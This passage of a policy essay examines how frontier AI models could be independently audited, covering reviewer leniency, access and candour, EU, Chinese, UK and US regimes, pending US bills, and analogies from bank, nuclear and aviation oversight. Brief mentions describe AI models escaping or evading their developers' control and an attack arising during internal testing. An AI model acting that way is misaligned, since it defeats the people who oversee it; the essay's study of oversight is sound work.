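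Licensing keeps out unqualified reviewers, but if developers can pick any licensed organisation, leniency still attracts business. The FRONTIER Act relies on "independent verification organizations", an idea promoted by Fathom, whose model has the government license these bodies to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But government certification did not make audits reliable in Gujarat, where plants chose their auditors from firms the regulator had certified. The regulator renewed the certificates every two years and could withdraw them for false reports.

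Compulsory rotation, which makes a company change its auditor every few years, reduces the value of keeping any one client. Britain requires it for listed companies. In the United States, three former heads of the financial regulator supported it after Enron, but Congress didn't adopt it. Gujarat had also limited each firm to three consecutive years at a plant, but that wasn't enough. An auditor who leaves one client still wants to attract the next, and a reputation for leniency helps. There are so few leading AI developers that a reviewer would soon run out of new clients, and each change would waste knowledge that took months to acquire.

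Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors, in either direction, so that reviewers are less likely to go easy on a future employer or a former team. In a field with only a few dozen organisations, this excludes a lot of expertise, because people who have built large models are often the best at finding problems with them. Barring reviewers only from auditing their own former employer would lose less expertise than barring them from auditing any developer. Reviewers who still own shares in a developer should also have to sell them or stay out of its audits, since a cooling-off period doesn't remove that financial interest.

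A reviewer who could be sued for a misleading report has more reason not to soften it. But many evaluators are small non-profits that couldn't pay a $20 million penalty, let alone $60 million. They could buy insurance, but the insurer would then bear most of the penalty. Courts would also struggle to distinguish a reviewer who hid a flaw from one who honestly missed it. If they punished honest mistakes, reviewers might refuse difficult work or qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could use them. Limiting liability to deliberate or reckless misstatements would avoid much of this problem.

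A developer that is liable for the harm its model causes has a stronger reason to want a thorough audit. This may do more good than holding the reviewer liable, because it changes what the client asks the reviewer for. But it works poorly when the harm is so large that paying for it would bankrupt the developer, or so widespread that nobody could trace it to one model.

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident wants to know the real risk beforehand. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That association grew into the TÜV inspection organisations. An AI insurer could similarly choose the auditor itself and offer a lower premium to a developer with a credible audit.

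Boiler explosions are frequent and independent enough for insurers to learn from their claims. But a failure in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers at once, and insurers have few past cases to help them set a price. Insurers also care only about the losses they cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of harm, the insurer bears 1% of the cost. Insurers are therefore better placed to demand good audits for ordinary business failures than for catastrophes.

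Rotation, pooled funds and cooling-off periods all reduce what a reviewer can lose by being honest, but they don't make a false report more likely to be discovered. The arrangement closest to the one that succeeded in Gujarat would have an outside body appoint and pay the reviewer, and inspectors check a sample of the reviewer's work.

### Access, search and candour together

Suppose an AI model has a serious flaw. The reviewer has an 80% chance of getting enough access to reveal it and, with that access, a 75% chance of finding it. An honest reviewer reports every flaw they find, so the audit has a 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% chance of exposing this one. A reviewer who wants to keep the client reports only one in three of the flaws they find, about the rate at which Gujarat's ordinary audits recorded violations. This reduces the chance of exposing the flaw to 0.8 × 0.75 × ⅓ = 20%.

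Suppose each reviewer also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. If *s* is the probability that the audit exposes a flaw, the chance that a model with a clean report is nevertheless flawed is

0.1(1 − *s*) / [0.1(1 − *s*) + 0.9 × 0.95].

A clean report from the honest reviewer lowers the risk from the original 10% to 4.5%, while one from the accommodating reviewer lowers it only to 8.6%.

| Reviewer | Chance of exposing a flaw | Risk left after a clean report |
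|---|---|---|
| Honest, with the original access | 60% | 4.5% |
| Honest, with access that would reveal any flaw | 75% | 2.8% |
| Accommodating, with the original access | 20% | 8.6% |
| Accommodating, with access that would reveal any flaw | 25% | 8.1% |
| Accommodating, with that access and a perfect search | 33% | 7.2% |

Better access helps much less when reviewers are unlikely to report what they find. Even if an accommodating reviewer found every flaw, their clean report would leave more risk than one from an honest reviewer with ordinary access and skill. So a developer that gives reviewers more access but keeps the power to choose and drop them may add little to the value of a clean report.

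Readers usually can't tell which kind of reviewer wrote a report. If they think the two kinds are equally likely, they should still put the risk at about 6.6% after a clean report, even when the reviewer was honest. A careful developer therefore gets less credit than it deserves, which gives it a reason to let someone else appoint the reviewer.

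## What powers do government examiners of AI systems have?

Even if an outside body appoints and pays a reviewer, the developer can refuse access unless a law requires it. As of December 2026, the EU and China have AI laws that let officials demand access to a model or information about it. The British and American governments test models before release only when the developer agrees. Two bills in the US Congress would change this. One would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed private reviewers, and the other would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release.

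| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who reviews | Must the developer give access? | Can the authority stop a release? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The AI Office, or experts the European Commission appoints | Yes, including source code | It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No duty to publish an evaluation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Government staff | No | No | Depends on the agreement |
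| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Government staff | No | No | Depends on the agreement |
| China's generative AI rules | In force | The developer tests, and officials check | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes, by refusing registration or suspending a service | A list of registered services |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Any outside reviewer the developer chooses to use | No | No | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
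| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires | Yes, including internal use | Yes, by emergency order | Summaries and redacted reports |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | The NSA | Yes | Yes, within time limits | No publication rule reported |

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it requested are insufficient to judge whether the developer obeys the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which is a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to belong to this group. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by alerting the office.

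The Commission can also appoint experts to do the work. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. They fully qualify as examiners because the developer doesn't choose them and can't replace them with more lenient ones.

The Commission can request access to the model through an API, which lets other software send it queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 doesn't mention weights. A broad reading of "technical means" would cover them, but a developer could contest that reading. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

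A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before a release, so the office will often examine a model that people already use. If the office finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that doesn't comply. But if the model's weights are public, a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

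The Act is weaker on models that a company uses only internally. It mostly governs models on the EU market and exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market. A model that only the developer's staff use may therefore fall outside Article 92, at least if no product depends on it. Yet some of the most serious incidents so far, including the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during internal tests.

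Routine outside testing in the EU comes from the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signatories promise that both their own staff and independent outside evaluators will test their highest-risk models. The company appoints these evaluators. Researchers have proposed the access levels AL1 to AL3 because it is still undecided how much access evaluators should get.

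The promise has two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model poses about the same level of that risk as a model that has already been through the process, or less. It can also proceed without an outside evaluator if it searched early for a qualified one and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, the company has to allow for the additional uncertainty in its own assessment.

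Both exceptions are sensible in principle, since a small update to a safe model doesn't need a month of outside testing and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if none are available. But there are only a few dozen evaluators in the world, so the second exception could apply often. A developer might also offer poor terms, find no evaluator willing to accept them, and then rely on that exception. The AI Office could respond by using Article 92 to send its own experts, which is the main reason the power is valuable even if the office seldom uses it.

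### Access by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but no statute lets it demand access to a model. A developer can refuse a test, limit it or end the cooperation. The institute can still see a good deal through voluntary agreements, as its joint work with OpenAI in 2025 showed. But these agreements depend on the developer's continued goodwill, and a developer has less reason to sign one if it has something to hide.

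CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, works in the same way. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 would extend this approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order requires agencies to develop a framework that lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

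Because the White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary, it gives the government no right to appoint a company's external auditor, set the terms of access or block a release. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against a company that falsely claimed to have been audited, because it has the power to act against deceptive claims and demand documents when it investigates them. But the FTC's power is for investigating suspected wrongdoing by any business, and doesn't give officials a routine way to test a model before its public release.

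### China's registration of public services

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, these requirements cover chatbots for the general public. Officials can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works. They can also require it to provide technical help with an inspection.

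A 2024 technical standard describes the company's own assessment. The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 from it. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company uses separate questions to check that the model refuses when it should.

The standard mainly covers what a chatbot tells its users, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could do well on these questions and still be very good at hacking. The rules also don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they do little to regulate internal use. China therefore has stronger control over releases than the EU, but its rules address different dangers. The regulator publishes the names of registered services, so the public can see that a service passed but not how well it did.

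### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The most detailed U.S. plan for compulsory review is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
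| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

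Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that it covers only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It might miss one of them. A developer has to pass both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. It wouldn't need an audit, even if its model were the most capable in the world. (The figures include affiliates, so a rich parent company would change the result.)

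The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This reassures smaller companies, but the restriction is odd from a safety standpoint because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If a dangerous model needed only 10²⁵ operations to train, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to change the law to cover it.

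### The yearly audit and the licensed verifier

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer would hire the auditor and could pay it, but the payment couldn't depend on the results, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would get timely access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, but the developer could require it to work on site and could restrict note-taking and copying.

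A company partly chooses its own framework, so the bill has the Under Secretary set minimum requirements. For the very large developers, the bill also adds a different kind of review, in which an "independent verification organization" judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

To meet the standard, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons, commit crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

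Under this test, a verifier has to estimate both how likely a model is to help with a biological weapon and how valuable benefits such as faster medical research or cheaper software would be. A red team knows little about the second question. A developer could defend a fairly dangerous model by forecasting enormous benefits. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to audit but might ban a model that would save far more lives than it endangered. Commerce could narrow the verifiers' discretion through its rules on assessments.

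The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers broad access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that a company uses only internally. It doesn't list weights or source code, but it covers "all other information reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer's security rules would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. A developer that refused access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court counted a 30-day refusal as one violation, the maximum would be $30 million, far less than the EU could impose on a company of that size. But the court could also order the developer to comply.

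A verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the verifier has seven days after that to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier learns that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because the model has changed, it must issue a new report within seven days.

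The public gets a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The public copy must describe the type of material removed and the reason, which METR and Redwood Research couldn't do in their pilot at OpenAI. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive reports can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad. The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One clause requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, while two others provide only for a redacted audit report.

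### Would the verifiers be examiners?

Commerce would license the verifiers, but the developer would "retain" one. The bill doesn't specify who pays, though "retain" suggests that the developer does. It also doesn't stop a developer from dropping a verifier after a harsh report. Commerce would have to write the rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. A verifier would be only partly an examiner, because it would carry out its public duties for a private client.

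One provision encourages verifiers to report the weaknesses they find. If a model that a verifier approved is later found to fall short of the standard, the verifier loses its licence unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. In the softening calculation from the previous section, this raises the penalty for leaving a fault out of a report, but only if the fault is later discovered.

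Another provision, however, would make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost a business in a $5 billion cyberattack would have no claim against the verifier, however careless it had been. Some protection is reasonable, but this immunity also covers recklessness outside that exception, so a careless verifier would risk losing little more than its licence.

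The government itself would mostly read reports. The Under Secretary could see a verifier's unredacted assessment and the evidence behind it, and could order an extra assessment after an incident, which a verifier would also carry out. The bill gives Commerce no power to send its own testers into a company, and it doesn't mention CAISI. The sponsors' earlier discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had a section on CAISI and another protecting whistleblowers from retaliation. The July bill has neither, although members of the public, including employees, could report incidents to the Under Secretary confidentially.

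### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that broke such an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

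Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the decision is due by 10 April. The provisional order expires on 15 April at the latest, so the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order by then. A final order issued on 15 April would last until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

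During the provisional stage, a developer can bring only constitutional claims to court. It could therefore lose up to 45 days of business before a judge looked at the evidence, and the bill offers no compensation if the Secretary was wrong. That is a serious power to give one official, but a court case lasting months would make an emergency order useless. It helps that the Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts.

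The drafting leaves it unclear when the power applies. "Imminent catastrophic risk" means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present or impending, and the disaster itself could be years away. But a court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. A developer and the Secretary could therefore disagree about whether the power covers a dangerous model that hasn't yet come close to hurting anyone.

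The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill would also take effect slowly, with only the emergency powers available from the first day. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the rules for verifiers would be due by late August, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to hire their first auditors. If Commerce licensed the first available verifier in September 2027, the very large developers would have until September 2028 to hire one.

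### Gottheimer's proposal for government review

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, has proposed the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. Developers would also hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have "full access" to do so, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

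Each review would last 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This clause stops an understaffed agency from blocking a product indefinitely. But an NSA with too many models to review would clear some by default, much as patent examiners who run out of time tend to grant the patent.

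The two bills would catch different failures. Under Gottheimer's bill, the NSA would examine a model for weapons risks before the public had it, whereas the FRONTIER Act has no routine approval before release. But Gottheimer's review begins when a company wants to release a model, so an accident during internal use might happen before the NSA saw the model. His bill's reported list of dangers also leaves out models that evade their developers' control, which the FRONTIER Act covers.

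Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. Clearances matter most in tests involving weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. They matter less for checking, for example, whether managers followed their own release policy.

### Where the bills stand

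Neither bill is law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and shows that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Gottheimer announced his bill in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. It also went to two House committees. If either bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

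OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent assessment but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's support makes the requirement harder to dismiss as unworkable, because the bill would cover the company. A large developer may also prefer one federal audit to several state ones.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan released an outline on 19 November but had not published the full text by the end of the month.

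Senate negotiators have been discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but without the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

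### State laws, and whether they would survive

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model safety measure, SB 315.

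California's two newer laws deal with reviewers. SB 813 covers verification standards, and AB 1405 covers a registry of evaluators. A registry can help a hospital or an insurer find a qualified reviewer, but being listed doesn't give a reviewer access to a developer's files.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override much of this by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the bar appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". A registry might survive, because its obligations fall mainly on evaluators. States could also keep rules to protect children and general laws that don't single out AI developers.

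The bill sets no delayed start for its ban on state rules, but the federal framework and audit duties begin a year after enactment. During that year, a developer might not have to follow either the state rules or the new federal ones.

At a debate in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said. The June discussion draft included the three-year limit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the same event that companies need a consistent standard across all 50 states and that conflicting rules burden smaller businesses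 most.

Trahan's November outline would do the opposite, keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal one and overriding weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours, so the federal deadline would presumably apply. A state law that provided for state-appointed auditors but required fewer reports would be much harder to classify.

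The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Until Congress or a court settles this, developers have to treat the state laws as binding.

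## Do government examiners do better than private auditors?

Of the two bills in Congress, Gottheimer's would rely on a government agency to judge powerful AI models, while the FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers. Banking, nuclear power, aviation and pollution control have used government examiners for decades, so they offer some evidence on how well officials do this kind of work.

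A government examiner doesn't have to negotiate for access if the law obliges the company to open its files. The examiner may also have information that no private auditor has, such as intelligence that a foreign state is trying to steal a developer's weights. The examiner doesn't lose fees by writing a harsh report. The examiner's agency can often order the company to fix a fault, whereas an auditor can only report it.

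Government examiners also have drawbacks. Agencies usually pay specialists much less than AI companies do, so they may have few people who can run a difficult test. Officials answer to politicians, who may want them to go easy on a company that matters to the economy. Some agencies must promote the industry they regulate, and some examiners hope to work in it later. Examiners also tend to keep their findings confidential, so the public may not learn that an examination was poor until something goes wrong.

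### Two examiners for the same banks

An American bank examiner visits a bank, reads its records, reviews its loans and questions its managers. The examiner's team then rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, management, ability to meet withdrawals and three other factors. A poor rating can make the bank's deposit insurance more expensive and stop it from opening branches or merging with another bank.

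Banks can choose their regulator, so researchers can't easily tell whether a regulator is lenient or just happens to supervise healthy banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule from the 1990s that makes state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule determines who examines a bank next, so on average both kinds of examiner see the same banks in the same condition. The study covered 1996 to 2010 and included only banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination.

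Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. The table shows the federal examiners' share of all rating changes. Each bank alternated between a state examiner and a federal one, which was either the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

| Federal examiner | Share of downgrades | Share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 73% | 35% |
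| FDIC | 60% | 46% |
| Both together | 62% | 45% |

The gap was widest in the ratings of management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. Banks also seem to have prepared for the tougher federal examinations, because their reported costs, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters beforehand. The true difference between the examiners may therefore be larger than the difference in their ratings.

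Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the tougher examiners were also more accurate by looking at what happened to the banks later. When federal examiners had rated a bank worse than state examiners did, it was more likely to become a "problem bank". An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings raised the likelihood by 40%. This test is partly circular, because regulators define a problem bank by a rating of 4 or 5. But states with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures, and their banks had more trouble repaying the government's bailout money after the 2008 crisis. Lending grew just as fast after a federal examination as after a state one, so the toughness didn't obviously hurt borrowers, at least in the short run.

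None of this proves that leniency caused the failures. In the paper published in 2014, Agarwal and colleagues wrote only that inconsistent examiners "may" make regulation less effective, though they had stated this as a finding in their 2013 draft.

State examiners were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and also where their departments lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no evidence that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. These findings suggest that a government that relies on its AI companies for economic growth should worry more about that reliance and its examiners' budget than about examiners wanting jobs at those companies.

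The study compared two kinds of government examiner, so we can't use it to judge how a private auditor would have rated the same banks. But it does show that an examiner on a public salary can still lose a bank to another regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator after its existing ones had questioned its property appraisals and some of its loans. State banking departments often advertise their "accessibility" to banks deciding where to register. An official who wants to keep supervising a bank has some of the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

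### Faults that examiners found and didn't act on

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of its new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed it the next day. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, blamed SVB's managers first but admitted that its own supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action".

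Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) examiners had access to its records and the power to act. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review, SVB had 31 unresolved findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed its interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but until November 2022 they raised them only as written advice or spoken comments. They didn't downgrade the bank until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months on an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to repairs, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

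In interviews, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to have stronger proof before criticising one. The Federal Reserve points out that no written policy required this, but staff picked it up from meetings and from how their superiors behaved. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a similar informal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. Political direction can evidently weaken an examination even when nobody orders examiners to ignore a fault.

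Limited resources also played a part. From 2016 to 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the FDIC blamed a lack of resources for its poor supervision of Signature Bank, which failed in the same month as SVB, only a day after the FDIC downgraded it.

Critics think SVB's examiners also focused on the wrong problems. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that they had not prioritised their findings or directed them at the financial risks that caused the bank to fail. The list of 31 unresolved findings largely supports this. More than a dozen concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, while six concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals and only one concerned its modelling of interest rates. An AI examiner could similarly report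 many minor faults to a developer and miss the one that leads to a disaster.

The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington grades the regional branches on how well they supervise banks. From 2019 to 2022 it gave the San Francisco branch, which supervised SVB, only the two highest grades, and in 2022 it praised the SVB team's "superior ability". But Board staff who took part in these assessments also helped decide the banks' ratings, so they were partly grading their own decisions. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want for AI would need to stay out of the audits it later inspects.

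Confidentiality kept all this from the public. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Officials discussed removing him but decided not to, partly because it might have signalled to the market that SVB was in decline, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). Banks are a special case, since a rumour of trouble can cause the very run that examiners want to prevent. Reporting that an AI model's safeguards are weak cannot cause a run. Attackers could exploit the technical details, which is a reason for examiners to withhold those details but still publish their conclusion.

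SVB's private auditor, KPMG, didn't raise the alarm either. It approved the bank's accounts about two weeks before the bank failed. The examiners had at least recorded most of the bank's weaknesses, but the comparison is uneven because KPMG's job was to check whether the accounts were fair, not whether the bank was well run.

SVB is also a single case, and people studied it because it failed. When examiners quietly persuade a bank to fix a problem, nobody publishes a review. The failure is strong evidence that access, legal power and a public salary aren't enough to make examiners act, but we can't learn much from it about how often they do.

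### Inspectors who work at the plant

In the 1970s, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American nuclear safety agency, spent much of their time at power plants reading records and less of it watching people work or taking their own measurements, according to a history on the NRC's website. In 1977 the agency decided to station inspectors at the plants full-time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts that the agency started with 20 in 1978, sped up the programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and had one at every operating site by 1981. Each site now has at least two of these resident inspectors, with an office there.

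Someone who sees the same colleagues every day for years may start to think like them. The NRC (2022) therefore limits an inspector to seven years at one plant, discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with people there. Under its current manual, inspectors also spend at least one week a year at another site, and they have to spread some of their visits over nights and weekends, including the hours from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. (NRC (2026) sets a handover of about three months when a new inspector takes over.)

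Rotating inspectors so that they don't become too friendly with a plant's staff also removes people who have learned how the plant works. The NRC (1997) found that its resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past and that their turnover had risen in each of the previous four years. It still monitors whether it can recruit and keep them.

It is hard to say how much safer resident inspectors have made nuclear plants, because every operating site had one within about three years, leaving no plants without them for comparison, and the industry changed in many other ways after Three Mile Island. But the NRC introduced them because an outsider who visits for a week mostly sees what the company has written down, while a resident can see what people do, and that reason applies closely to AI.

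A resident examiner at an AI developer would have a stronger position than the evaluators who entered OpenAI in November. The agency would choose the examiner, and the law could let the examiner talk to any employee without telling the company. Examiners could also watch how staff use unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Placing two residents at each of five developers would require only ten people. But no two people could assess a model's skills in biology, hacking and deception by themselves, so they would need support from specialists, like those the NRC's residents can call on from its regional offices.

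Seven years would be too long for an examiner's posting. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, and an examiner posted when it was released would have spent most of that time relearning the job as the technology changed. But if an agency limited postings to two years, a three-month handover would take up an eighth of each one.

### Boeing and delegated checks

American aviation regulation relies more on the companies themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft meet safety rules. It does this because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and because the people who designed a part usually understand it best.

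Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know this. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials about the software. Congressional investigators also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

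The FAA had the legal power to ask for any document about Boeing's MCAS software. But its officials didn't know the software had changed, so they had no reason to ask. An AI examiner could easily be in the same position, since developers adjust their models and filters far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft. The power to compel access therefore works best when developers must also report every significant change, or when someone on site would notice one.

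The case is a strong argument against letting a developer's own staff certify its models, but a weaker one against the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who would work for a separate organisation and couldn't have a manager at the developer. The developer would still hire them, though, and they would depend on it to tell them what had changed.

In 1996, about twenty years before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Congress removed one supposed cause of the agency's closeness to the industry by taking the promotion of air travel out of its mission. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Moving CAISI elsewhere might reduce the pressure to be lenient, but the FAA's experience suggests that this wouldn't be enough if CAISI still relied on developers for most of its information.

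### Which factories to inspect

A hired auditor usually examines what the contract covers, while a government examiner can often choose what to examine. That discretion may be an advantage if the examiner knows where to look, or a danger if the examiner spares companies with friends in government. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this in Gujarat, the Indian state where some of the same researchers had studied factories' hired auditors.

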